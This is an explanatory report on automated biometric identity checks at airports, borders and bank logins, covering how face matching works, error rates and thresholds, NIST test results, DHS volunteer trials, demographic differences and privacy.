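# Automated identity checks at checkpoints and logins: reliability, bias and privacy

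## What does an automated identity check do?

An automated identity check uses software, rather than an officer or clerk, to decide whether a person is who they claim to be. Most of these checks rely on biometrics, the automated recognition of people by physical or behavioral traits such as their face, fingerprints, irises, voice or way of typing. Airports use them at security lines and boarding gates, governments use them at borders, and banks and online services use them when someone opens an account or logs in.

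Checkpoints mostly use faces, because every passport already carries a photograph and a camera works without touch. Phones can be unlocked with either a face or a fingerprint. Immigration and criminal databases also store fingerprints, and *Challenges in Biometrics* (Schuckers, 2026) lists other uses, such as paying for school meals in parts of Europe and tracking infants' vaccinations in Bangladesh. Iris images are rarer. Some immigration databases hold them but passports seldom do, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software. Voice is used mainly on the telephone, where some banks use it to recognise callers. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, which set rules for logging in to US government services, forbid the use of voice.

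### A traveller at the checkpoint

At a checkpoint, a traveller lays a passport on a reader and looks into a camera. The check starts with the document, because even a perfect match with a forged passport would not prove who the traveller is. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, has its document checkers establish that an ID is genuine before anyone compares it with its holder.

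The camera takes a photograph, and detection software finds the face, crops it and turns it upright. This sometimes fails because the traveller is too short for the camera, light from a window overexposes the face, or a scarf covers half of it. If the system obtains no usable image or template, it makes no comparison, and the result is a capture failure.

After the software finds a face, it checks whether the image is good enough to use. Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions within which face recognition should work. It covers light, blur, resolution, expression, closed eyes and anything that hides part of the face. It also limits the angle of the head to about 8 degrees of roll and 5 degrees of turning sideways or tilting up or down. If an image fails, a good checkpoint prompts the traveller to fix the problem, for example by taking off sunglasses, and then tries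 again. Ready-made software can rate photographs (Grother, 2024), but how they are taken still matters. A bad picture can make a person look unlike themselves to the software, and a very small or blurred one can also make two strangers look alike. Around the same point, the system may run liveness detection, which tests whether the sample comes from a live person present now rather than from a printout or a mask.

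Next, a neural network turns the cropped face into a template, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred. The developer trains the network on many photographs so that pictures of the same person yield similar lists and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones. No single number stands for the nose or the distance between the eyes. Liguori (2026), in *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation*, notes that the template is invertible, meaning that someone who has the numbers can work back towards the face.

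The software does the same with the reference photograph, here the one stored in the passport's chip, and compares the two templates to produce a similarity score. Developers keep their formulas secret, but a common one is the cosine of the angle between two templates *a* and *b*, which is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). It is 1 when the templates point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

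Products score matches on different scales. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to the agency's published test results, mentions scales that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 and from 300 to 10,000. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, with two recent products. One returns 6803.72 and the other 0.4118, and both scores indicate a strong match. A score is also not a probability, so 0.41 does not mean a 41 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same man.

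The system declares a match if the score reaches a threshold, which the operator of the checkpoint chooses as a matter of policy. The gate then opens or the officer's screen shows a match. If the score falls short, the last step on TSA's list is to resolve the non-match by hand, which in practice means that an officer compares the traveller with the passport and perhaps asks a few questions. A non-match means only that the two photographs scored below the threshold, which can happen because of fraud, ten years of ageing or a badly lit booth.

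### Two errors and one threshold

The comparison can make two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly calls a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that it wrongly calls a mismatch. To measure these rates, a tester runs the software on many pairs of photographs, already knowing whether each pair shows the same person, and counts the scores on the wrong side of the threshold.

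Suppose a tester makes 1,000 genuine attempts, in which people present their own passports, and 1,000 impostor attempts, in which they present someone else's. The figures below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Threshold | Genuine attempts rejected | FNMR | Impostor attempts accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| 80 | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% |

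Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 stops 19 more impostors but turns away 40 more honest travellers. With the same software and photographs, changing the threshold can only reduce one error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better algorithm or better pictures. A false match rate (FMR) is of little use without the matching false non-match rate (FNMR), because a system that rejects everybody has an FMR of zero.

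Operators usually favour a low FMR because, as NIST explains, a person whom the system wrongly rejects can often try again or prove their identity another way. Retries also give impostors more chances, so the international standard for biometric testing has a separate pair of terms, false accept rate and false reject rate, for whole transactions in which a person may make several attempts. Many product sheets mix up the two pairs of terms.

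The chance that a rejected traveller is an impostor depends on how common impostors are, as well as on these two rates. If 10 of 10,000 travellers carry another person's passport, then at the table's rates for a threshold of 80, the system rejects about 500 honest people and nearly all of the 10 impostors. Roughly 98 per cent of the people it sends to the officer have done nothing wrong, so an officer who treats each rejection as a probable fraud will be mistaken nearly every time.

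The measured FMR also depends on which pairs of people are tested. NIST recommends using pairs of different people who share sex, age and ethnicity, because telling a young man from an old woman is easy and few impostors would borrow the passport of someone who looks so unlike them. Error rates can also differ between groups defined by race, sex, age, skin tone or place of birth. NIST calls such a gap a "demographic differential" rather than "bias" because "bias" already has too many meanings. A system normally applies one fixed threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust the threshold for each person, so the same setting can produce quite different error rates for different groups.

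### Searching a gallery

The traveller with the passport went through one-to-one verification, in which the system compared a person with a single claimed identity. Some checkpoints require no document and instead use one-to-many identification, in which the software searches a gallery of enrolled people for a match to the person at the camera. In a field demonstration that TSA describes, US Customs and Border Protection loads a gallery in advance with templates made from photographs that passengers had given to the government. It then compares the live checkpoint photograph with these templates and sends back the result.

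Searches have their own error rates because each search combines many comparisons into one answer. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return a match. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to find them. A stricter threshold lowers the FPIR but raises the FNIR, just as it lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR.

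Searching is the harder task. When the person at the camera is not in the gallery, the software must give a low score to every single entry, and each entry is one more chance of a false match. If the comparisons were independent of one another, a gallery of *N* people would give

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*,

which is close to *N* × FMR as long as the product is small. Take an FMR of one in a million. For a gallery of 300 people, about one planeload, the formula gives an FPIR of 0.03 per cent. For a gallery of 100,000, roughly the upper size that Grother suggested in 2024 for paperless travel from check-in to immigration, it gives 9.5 per cent. Real galleries depart from the formula. They contain relatives and people of similar origin, whose faces score higher against each other, and some products adjust their scores to the size of the gallery. Still, the direction holds, and it explains why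 an airline prefers to search the passengers booked on one flight rather than everyone in the airport.

Who is harmed by an error depends on the purpose of the search. At a boarding gate, a missed match delays an honest passenger, while a false match might let a stowaway fly without a ticket, to use NIST's example. In a search for duplicate visa applications, a missed match is the dangerous error, because someone the country has already refused can apply under a new name without the search finding their old photograph.

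Grother separates "lights out" identification, where the system's answer stands unless somebody objects, from investigation, where the software returns a ranked list of candidates and a person picks among them. Investigators can set the match threshold at zero and look at the top eight faces. A boarding gate needs a threshold above zero, because at zero every stranger would match someone.

### A customer with a phone

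Another example is a bank customer who logs in on a phone. During an earlier set-up, the phone photographed the customer's face, stored a template, and generated a pair of cryptographic keys for logging in to the bank. The private key stays on the phone, and the bank keeps the public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. Consumers know such keys as passkeys.

At login, the bank's server sends the phone a challenge, a long random number that it has not used before. The phone asks for a face scan. Its camera captures the face, and software tests for liveness, computes a new template and compares it with the stored one. A score above the threshold counts as a match. This is the same one-to-one procedure used at a checkpoint, except that the phone's maker sets the threshold instead of the checkpoint's operator. A match unlocks the private key, which the phone uses to sign the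 challenge. The phone returns the signature, and the bank checks it against the public key. Because every challenge is new, a thief cannot log in by reusing a recorded reply.

The bank receives confirmation that a particular phone was present and that the check on it succeeded, but never the face scan. A false match therefore helps only an attacker who has the phone in hand. NIST recommends comparing biometrics on the device because a central server that compares everybody's is open to attack on a larger scale. NIST's rules also require deleting the fresh scan and any data derived from it once the login is over.

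This check also has a fallback, but no officer is involved. Under the same rules, a system may allow five failed biometric attempts in a row, or ten if it has adequate liveness detection. After that, it must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. At 50 failures, or 100 with liveness detection, it must turn off the biometric and offer another method that the user has already set up, often a PIN. A thief who has watched the owner type the PIN can therefore get in without fooling the camera.

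Security specialists group login evidence into three kinds of factor: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone or a security key; and something you are, such as a face or fingerprint. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires at least two different kinds. A password plus a security question does not qualify, since both are things a person knows and a scammer can get both in one phone call. The phone login qualifies because it combines something the customer has, the key on the device, with something the customer is, the face that unlocks it. NIST allows biometrics only alongside a physical device and requires a non-biometric alternative for anyone who wants one. Some services also use risk-based authentication, in which software scores the risk of each login from signals such as device, place and behaviour and asks for more proof when the score is high.

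### Identity proofing and authentication

That login established that the person who set up the phone, or at least someone the phone could not tell apart from them, had come back. It did not establish the customer's name. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes authentication as giving reasonable assurance, on return visits, that today's user is the same as the earlier one.

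Identity proofing establishes who that user is when an account is opened or recovered. According to NIST's *Glossary*, the service collects enough information to single out one person (resolution), checks that the documents are authentic and belong to a real identity (validation), and then checks that the applicant is the rightful holder of that identity (verification). For online verification, software often compares a selfie with the photograph on a driving licence or passport. The service opens the account and ties a phone, a password or a key to it only after these checks. The guidelines that NIST finalised in July 2025 set separate requirements for proofing and authentication.

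The identity check at enrolment and the check at login can fail independently. A fraudster who opens an account in a stranger's name and enrols his own face will pass every later login, because he is the person who enrolled. An honest customer who loses her phone may be locked out of an account that was properly opened. She must then prove her identity again, and an attacker who can't get past the login can try the same route by pretending to have lost a phone.

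### What "reliable" covers

A claim that a face check is reliable may be about capture, matching or resistance to fakes, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Capture failures are easy to overlook because they never reach the comparison, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) excludes them. Suppose that, of 1,000 travellers, 30 give no usable photograph and 10 of the other 970 are wrongly rejected. The FNMR is about 1 per cent, but 4 per cent of all travellers end up at the officer's desk, which is the figure a queue manager will care about.

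Matching rates leave out deliberate deception. Testers measure FMR with "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own faces against someone else's record without trying to look like that person. A matcher with a very low FMR may well accept a good photograph of the right person, since the photograph does match. Faces are not secret, and most are on the internet. Schuckers quotes the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who wrote in 2001, "It is 'liveness', not secrecy, that counts." Schuckers treats the comparison and the liveness test as separate questions, and a sample has to pass both.

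Standards treat liveness detection as part of presentation attack detection. In a presentation attack, the attacker holds something up to the sensor, such as a printed photo, a silicone mask or a fingerprint cast in gelatin. Some tests analyse only the image. Others flash random colours at the face and check for the reflection, or prompt the person to blink or smile at a given moment. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds a false image or video directly into the software. Tests that check for paper edges or screen glare will not detect this, so the system must also verify that its images come from a real camera.

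## How often do biometric matchers make mistakes?

Matching is the best-measured part of an identity check, because a tester needs only stored photographs and a reliable record of who is in them. Most of the public evidence on faces comes from NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which replaced the Face Recognition Vendor Test in July 2023. Developers from any country can submit software for free. NIST runs it as a black box on photographs that the developers never see and so cannot train on. Grother points out that the tests compare products but do not certify them.

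NIST sets a separate threshold for each product to give a chosen false match rate (FMR), for example one in a million pairs of strangers. It then reports the product's false non-match rate (FNMR) at that threshold. Measuring such a rare error takes millions of pairs, but photographs of just 10,000 people make almost 50 million pairs of strangers. An airport that uses the developer's threshold is assuming that the FMR at its own gates will be about the same.

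### Visa and border photographs

*FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), by the Lithuanian developer Neurotechnology, summarises NIST's results for one-to-one verification as of 19 October 2026. NIST listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers. The table below gives the lowest and median error rates among them. Neurotechnology competes in the test, but none of the lowest rates is its own.

| Photographs compared | FMR | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
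|---|---|---|---|
| Visa portrait and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots taken at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |

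The first row comes closest to a passport check. Out of 10,000 honest travellers, the best software would wrongly reject 14 and the median software 78, with the threshold set so that only one pair of strangers in a million would match. The visa portraits are mostly good, although some are photographs of paper prints. Officers took the border photographs with webcams, often in a hurry and sometimes with strong light behind the traveller. The eyes in these webcam photographs are on average only 38 pixels apart.

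Kiosk photographs are far harder to match because nobody supervised the camera. Many faces tilt downwards, some are partly outside the frame, and some pictures include bystanders. Even the best software fails to match one honest person in 30, even though this test allows ten times as many false matches as the first. Mostly the same developers compete in both tests, so most of the difference must come from the photographs.

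Accuracy also varies by product. The median FNMR is about twice the lowest for mugshots, nearly six times the lowest for visa and border photographs, and 17 times the lowest for pairs of border photographs. For kiosk photographs it is only four times the lowest, because even the best products perform poorly on them. The median is taken across developers, not installed systems, so an airport may well have bought something better. Lower-ranked software can still be quite good. In March 2026 Iris ID ranked only 112th on pairs of border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, but its FNMR was 1.08 per cent at an FMR of one in a million.

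A false match rate (FMR) of one in a million also makes the software look slightly more accurate than it is, because the test can include strangers who are easy to tell apart. According to Neurotechnology's description, the test leaves out pairs of different sexes but can still pair a man of 20 with a man of 60. The border photographs include nobody under 12, so these rates do not apply to young children.

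NIST has a similar test for one-to-many identification. It uses a photograph from an airport immigration lane to search a database of portraits that closely follow the international standard for passport pictures (NIST, 2021). IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier of border systems, announced in August that its algorithm ranked first on this test and on searches among 12 million mugshots. The company said the algorithm made over 40 per cent fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry.

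*NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, an ID Tech article on an earlier round of NIST's search tests, gives a false negative identification rate (FNIR) of 0.15 per cent for the Japanese company NEC and 0.10 per cent for the Chinese company SenseTime, both at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1 per cent. At that setting, SenseTime's software fails to find one in 1,000 enrolled people and returns a wrong name for one in 1,000 people who are not enrolled.

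### Gains since 2014

Two photographs of John Lennon used by Grother show how much face matching has improved. Products from 2024 and 2025 give the pair a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. Two products from 2014 failed to match it. With NEC's software from that year, one in 500 pairs of strangers would score as high as the Lennon pair. With software from Cogent, now part of the French group Thales, 48 in 100 would, so its score was nearly worthless as evidence.

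Broader results also show improvement, which matters because one pair of pictures could be unrepresentative. Grother plots the results of successive algorithms that Rank One Computing sent to NIST between 2017 and 2026, and calls the gains "broad" and "durable".

He also tested the algorithms on himself, enrolling his 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searching it with photographs from other years. In about 2023, algorithms ranked him first, with a high score, even when he wore sunglasses, stood in shadow or turned his head 60 degrees. In the 2026 edition they also managed a full profile and a head tilted by 55 degrees. Of three harder pictures, one returned him first but with a weak score, a single Chinese algorithm ranked him 15th for another, and the search with the third did not find him in the first 50 candidates. Photographs of one man can't give an error rate,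 but they show what sort of picture still causes trouble.

An operator gets these gains only by replacing its software. Grother lists using a "legacy algorithm" as a risk and advises buyers to write regular updates into their contracts. If IDEMIA's errors fell by more than 40 per cent in about a year, a customer still running the 2025 version gets at least two-thirds more errors on the same pictures than one running the new version.

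Companies that check identities online also need to take some care when they update their software. Biometric Update reported in *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) that a new version of the Onfido algorithm, sold by the security company Entrust, ranked 178th on visa and border photographs in January 2026, up from 289th for the previous version. NIST warns that thresholds often depend on the version as well as the developer. An operator that installs the new software and keeps the old threshold may end up with a very different false match rate (FMR).

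### Poor pictures

NIST (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors in face searches to long-term ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. The number of errors has since fallen a great deal, but seven years later Grother names the same causes, adding only children to the list.

A search with a poor picture can still find the right person. The 2019 report found that in at least 5 per cent of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score so weak that true and false matches overlapped. This is workable for an investigator who reviews a list of candidates, but an automatic gate relies on a score threshold, and any threshold low enough to admit these people would also admit strangers.

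Turned heads used to defeat face recognition, but they now cause few extra errors for the best algorithms. A difference in head angle of 45 degrees or more raises the lowest FNMR on visa and border photographs only from 0.14 to 0.24 per cent, whereas the median rises from 0.78 to 3.85 per cent. Searches with a full profile are harder. ROC (2024), formerly Rank One Computing, reported that several algorithms ranked the right person first among 1.6 million in about 95 per cent of searches. Those searches used police profiles, taken from a fixed angle in decent light, so side views from a corridor camera would presumably give worse results.

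Low resolution can also produce false matches. When Grother compared a face of 32 by 24 pixels with a stranger's face of 142 by 142, the software returned a high score. An image that small has little detail to distinguish one person from another, and it is far outside the range of images normally used to train a network, so the FMR rises at a fixed threshold. Turning the head to the side also increases both false matches and false non-matches.

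Raising the threshold would stop some of those false matches, but it would also turn away more of the honest people whose pictures are already poor. Grother advises keeping such pictures away from the matcher altogether. At a checkpoint, the image quality test therefore protects security as well as convenience, and an operator who loosens it to speed up the queue accepts more impostors. A strict test causes more capture failures, which then go to an officer.

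### Ageing and children

Similarity scores drop as the time between two photographs grows, because faces change. For adults and good software, the effect on one-to-one verification is now hard to see. The lowest false non-match rate (FNMR) for mugshots taken at least 12 years apart is 0.19 per cent, against 0.20 per cent for mugshots in general. The median developer's rate rises from 0.44 per cent for mugshots in general to 0.61 per cent for those taken at least 12 years apart.

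Face matchers can be less accurate for people enrolled as teenagers. Grother presents a test in which NIST enrolled 1.6 million people from photographs taken on arrival by air, with equal numbers by sex and age group, and ran 3.8 million searches with pictures of people taken 10 to 15 years later. An algorithm submitted in February 2024 by Clearview AI, an American company, missed 15.5 per cent of girls and 22.3 per cent of boys who were enrolled as young teenagers and searched ten years later. It was most accurate for people between 30 and 60.

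These miss rates are more than a hundred times the FNMR of the best software on visa and border photographs, but the two tests differ in more than age. A search among 1.6 million people needs a much stricter threshold than a comparison with one passport, so a drop in similarity that wouldn't cause a rejection at a passport gate can make a search miss the right person. Grother also notes that some algorithms do much better than others on the same teenagers, so part of the problem is the software.

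Many countries issue children's passports for only five years, which limits the errors that ageing causes at passport gates. Visa and immigration databases have no such limit on the age of a photograph. If a database holds a photograph of a girl at 13 and she applies again at 23 under another name, that algorithm has roughly a one in six chance of missing her. Replacing old photographs would help more than adjusting the threshold.

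Apple warns that Face ID, the face unlock on its phones, is more likely to make a false match for children under 13, because their features may not have fully developed. The same warning covers twins and siblings who look alike.

### Twins

Most of the points made so far about thresholds do not hold for identical twins. *Challenges for Face Recognition* (Busch, 2025) gives the example of Mei Ngan, a scientist at NIST, and her twin sister. A leading algorithm from IDEMIA gave their photographs a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. That is as strong as the evidence for the two Lennons, even though the sisters are different people. An operator who raised the threshold enough to separate them would turn away many people holding their own passports.

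An FMR measured on strangers does not show how well a phone is protected against its owner's twin, and many people have a twin. Grother puts identical twins at 0.7 per cent of the US population, or about one person in 140, and fraternal twins at 2.4 per cent. Multiple births made up 3.2 per cent of all US births in 2022.

NIST (2022) reported on whether algorithms could distinguish identical and fraternal twins, and Grother still lists twins among his caveats in 2026. He thinks people may be better than software at this if the photographs are good enough, since an examiner can look for a small mark that only one twin has. At a passport gate, confusing twins does harm only if one travels on the other's document. But in a search for people who hold two driving licences, every pair of identical twins with a licence each may raise an alarm.

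Twins also complicate the tests. Grother finds twins and siblings among the highest-scoring pairs of supposed strangers in NIST's collection of 12 million mugshots, along with people whom the police had filed under two identities. The software was right to match the people who had been filed twice. At very low error rates, then, some of the false matches a tester counts are clerical errors, and somebody has to look at the photographs to find out how many.

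### How false matches grow with the gallery

If the *N* comparisons in a search are independent, a person who is not enrolled has at least one false match with probability FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*. Each comparison correctly comes out as a mismatch with probability 1 − FMR, so all *N* do so with probability (1 − FMR)^*N*.

As long as the result is small, ten times as many people in the gallery bring ten times as many false alarms. With an FMR of one in a million, the shortcut *N* × FMR and the full formula give:

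| People in the gallery | *N* × FMR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63% |

The shortcut fails in the last row because some searches produce several false matches but count only once. An FMR that seems tiny for one comparison gives a wrong name in most searches of a million people.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many people walk past the camera. Grother gives the example of a casino that keeps photographs of 500 known cheats and sets its software to a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. Its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the system flags five innocent visitors. If it also catches one real cheat that day, five of its six alarms are false.

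An operator can rearrange the formula to find the FMR it needs, which for a small FPIR is the target FPIR divided by the size of the gallery. Keeping the FPIR at 0.1 per cent in a gallery of 12 million people requires an FMR of about one in 12 billion. Operators usually raise the threshold as the gallery grows, but this causes more missed matches, especially for people with old or poor photographs.

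Some search algorithms do not follow the formula. Grother reports that their FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. This is an advantage for a very large database, but it also means that a smaller gallery does little to reduce false alarms, which weakens the case for searching only the passengers on one flight. The FMR from a one-to-one test cannot predict how often these algorithms raise false alarms in a search, so the operator has to measure this on a gallery of the size it plans to use.

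### Fingerprints and irises

NIST tests fingerprint and iris software in much the same way, by running developers' programs on collections it keeps private. In May 2026 it published results for a Neurotechnology fingerprint algorithm in its *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)* (2026). NIST searched the prints of 1.6 million people for matches to 30,000 pairs of index fingerprints, about a third of which belonged to someone enrolled. At an FPIR of 0.1 per cent, the FNIR was 0.02 per cent, or about two misses in 10,000 searches. With flat prints of all ten fingers, searched against 3 million people, the FNIR rounded to zero at four decimal places.

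Searches using more fingers can still produce more errors when the prints come from a different collection. Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST's FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark* gives miss rates of 0.27 and 0.28 per cent for Thales on searches against rolled prints of ten fingers, which are taken by turning each finger from one edge of the nail to the other. These were the lowest rates NIST had recorded on that collection, but they are more than ten times Neurotechnology's rate with two fingers. They also measure only whether the right person ranked first, with no minimum match score required.

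For irises, NIST's *IREX 10* tests the kind of search used by prisons, borders and aid programmes. The collection holds one million iris images from 500,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology takes top spot in NIST iris recognition evaluation*. White men make up most of the test data, as NIST notes, so an overall error rate mainly reflects accuracy for them. For each developer, the main table lists the algorithm with the lowest miss rate (FNIR) at a false alarm rate (FPIR) of 1 per cent. That false alarm rate is ten times the 0.1 per cent used for the face and fingerprint results above, so the miss rates are not directly comparable.

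The fingerprint and face tests used different people, equipment and gallery sizes, so the low error rates for fingerprints do not show that fingerprints are more accurate than faces. A fair comparison would need the same volunteers to give both fingerprints and face images at the same place. The fingerprint results do show that two fingers are enough to search more than a million people with very few errors, provided that the prints are as good as those in NIST's collection.

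### What "99.9 per cent accurate" can mean

Vendors often advertise a single accuracy figure, such as 99.9 per cent. This could be the share of all comparisons that the software gets right, in which case it depends on what proportion of the test comparisons are between different people. If a test has 999 comparisons between strangers and one between two samples from the same person, a program that rejects everybody scores 99.9 per cent.

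The 99.9 per cent figure may instead be one minus the false match rate (FMR). In that case, the software wrongly matches one stranger in 1,000, a thousand times the rate in NIST's tests on visa and border photographs. In a search of 1,000 enrolled people, it would return a wrong match for 63 per cent of those who are not enrolled. Apple gives a far lower FMR for Face ID, about one in a million, but buyers cannot tell from that alone how often the phone will reject its owner.

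An accuracy figure usually describes how reliably the software recognises the right person. ID Tech reported NEC's false negative identification rate of 0.15 per cent as the system identifying people correctly 99.85 per cent of the time. This is true only of people in the gallery, and only at a false positive identification rate of 0.1 per cent. With a looser threshold, a vendor could advertise a higher figure for the same software and photographs, and that figure would not reflect the extra false alarms.

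The accuracy of search products is sometimes given as a rank-one rate, the share of searches in which the right person appears first in the results. ID Tech reports a rank-one rate of 98.7 per cent for the German company Cognitec. This measure is useful to an investigator, but an automatic gate uses a threshold, so judging it requires error rates measured at a threshold.

The type of photograph can change the accuracy figure just as much. In NIST's one-to-one tests in October 2026, the lowest FNMRs corresponded to 99.86 per cent accuracy on visa and border photographs and 96.7 per cent on kiosk photographs. A company selling an unattended kiosk can truthfully quote the first figure, but its customer will see accuracy much closer to the second.

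Ranks and percentage improvements don't show how often a matcher makes mistakes. A 40 per cent fall could take an error rate from 5 per cent to 3 per cent or from 0.10 per cent to 0.06 per cent, and IDEMIA Public Security's announcement of its first places gives neither a miss rate nor an FPIR. A buyer can do more with an error rate and its test conditions, such as an FNMR of 0.14 per cent at an FMR of one in a million when comparing visa portraits with webcam photographs from a staffed border. The buyer can then ask whether its own cameras take similar pictures and whether the version on offer is the one NIST tested.

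## How well do face checks work at airports and borders?

NIST tests how well software compares existing photographs. An airport also has to photograph travellers, find a decent picture to compare, and deal with people whose pictures don't match. Far fewer tests cover that whole process. The best public evidence comes from American trials with volunteers. The software in those trials matched at least 97 per cent of people in every group, and the worst results came from an earlier step, in which it looks for a face in the picture. Nobody knows how many impostors the checks stop. The problem that travellers in Europe notice is queueing.

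### The American checks

TSA uses two different kinds of face check. One is Credential Authentication Technology 2 (CAT-2), a machine at the document checker's desk that scans the traveller's ID, takes a photograph and compares the two (one-to-one verification). An officer deals with any mismatch. In January 2025 more than 80 airports had these machines, and TSA planned to put them in over 400, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says*.

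Touchless ID serves members of PreCheck, TSA's programme for passengers it has vetted in advance. Members who have signed up through an airline show no document. Instead, a camera sends their photograph to US Customs and Border Protection's (CBP) Traveler Verification Service, which searches for a match in a gallery of expected passengers. CBP uses the same service to check people arriving in the country and boarding some international flights, so a fault in it would affect those checks as well as TSA's.

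The two designs have different weaknesses. CAT-2 depends on its document test to catch forged IDs. A forged card would not help someone fool Touchless ID, because the reference picture comes from government records. But Touchless ID has to distinguish each passenger from everyone else in the gallery, and it cannot identify an honest passenger whose picture is missing from it.

### Tests with volunteers

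In May 2025, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent US agency, reported on TSA's use of face recognition. The accuracy figures available to them came from NIST tests on stored photographs and from tests with live volunteers run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes TSA and CBP.

The NIST and DHS figures are not directly comparable. NIST's lowest false non-match rate (FNMR) for visa and border photographs, 0.14 per cent, indicates how well the matching step can work with fairly good pictures. DHS runs scenario tests, in which recruited volunteers walk up to a machine, present an ID and look into the camera, so its results also reflect the lighting, the camera, and an ID photograph that may be small and several years old.

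DHS published its results on 17 January 2025. They covered eight uses of face recognition or face capture, and the tests of TSA's equipment involved more than 1,600 volunteers in 2023 and 2024. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and Nextgov reported these success rates:

| System and step | Overall | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-2, matching | over 99% | 98% (Black volunteers) |
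| Touchless ID prototype, finding the face | 93% | 88% |
| Touchless ID prototype, matching | over 99% | not given |
| Global Entry portals, matching | not given | 97% (ages 18 to 30) |

Global Entry is a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) programme that speeds up entry to the United States for pre-approved travellers. Its portals matched more than 99 per cent of people in the other age groups. Across CBP's systems, face matching succeeded for 98 per cent of people with darker skin and more than 99 per cent of people with lighter skin.

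DHS said its technology worked more than 99 per cent of the time on average, but that figure covers only "fully operational" systems and so leaves out the weakest result in the table. Before Touchless ID compares anything, a detection algorithm checks that the photograph contains a face. This step succeeded 88 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on skin tone and self-reported race, gender and age, according to the passages quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS releases 'comprehensive' report on use of face biometric systems*.

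The matching rate leaves out these capture failures. If 93 per cent of passengers pass the detection step and 99 per cent of those match, about 92 in 100 passengers get through without help. TSA quickly added a manual photo step, which takes two or three seconds. This is a small burden, but it falls on some groups more often than on others.

The PCLOB staff wrote that error rates for one-to-one matching did not vary by demographic group. That statement and the 98 per cent result for Black volunteers can both come from the same data. DHS had said that CAT-2's results did not vary *significantly*, and it designed this round of tests to detect only differences of 5 percentage points or more, so the tests could not distinguish a gap of one or two points from chance.

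The difference in match rates is large enough to matter if it is real. About 20 in 1,000 Black travellers would fail to match, compared with fewer than 10 in 1,000 white travellers, so Black travellers would be sent to an officer roughly twice as often. The CAT-2 test found no difference of 5 points or more, but it could not show that "rates do not vary". The nine-point spread in face detection exceeds the limit that DHS set for itself.

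Even the better figures are much worse than NIST's. A failure rate of 2 per cent is about 14 times the 0.14 per cent that the best software achieves on visa and border photographs. Some of the gap probably comes from the reference picture, because a driving licence is a worse source than a visa portrait. The threshold or the product may also contribute. DHS tested one system with people, while NIST's lowest rate comes from whichever developer did best on those photographs.

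CAT-2 took 23 seconds per person on average, and every demographic group was within a few seconds of that. At that rate, one machine can check about 156 people an hour if they have their passports ready.

Face matching has performed worse in working airports than in tests with volunteers. In 2018 the DHS Inspector General reviewed a CBP pilot programme that used face matching to confirm the departure of passengers on international flights. CBP could confirm only 85 per cent of them. The causes included poor network connections, too few staff and rushed boarding, none of which a better matching algorithm can fix.

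In a 2021 DHS trial of unattended cameras, most errors also arose while taking the photograph and only about one in four during matching, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. The trial tested five camera systems on 601 volunteers, pairing each system with ten matching algorithms. Many volunteers wore masks, so the trial is a poor guide to today's error rates. Still, buyers who already have a good matcher will probably gain more by spending on the camera and lighting than on better matching.

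### Four thousand alarms, two impostors

Suppose that 2 million travellers pass through face checks in a day, somewhat fewer than TSA screens on an average day. Suppose also that the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 0.2 per cent and that one traveller in a million is using someone else's ID. The software then rejects

1,999,998 × 0.002 ≈ 4,000

honest travellers. Only two impostors are there to be caught. If the software flags both, 2 of about 4,002 alarms are genuine, or one in 2,001.

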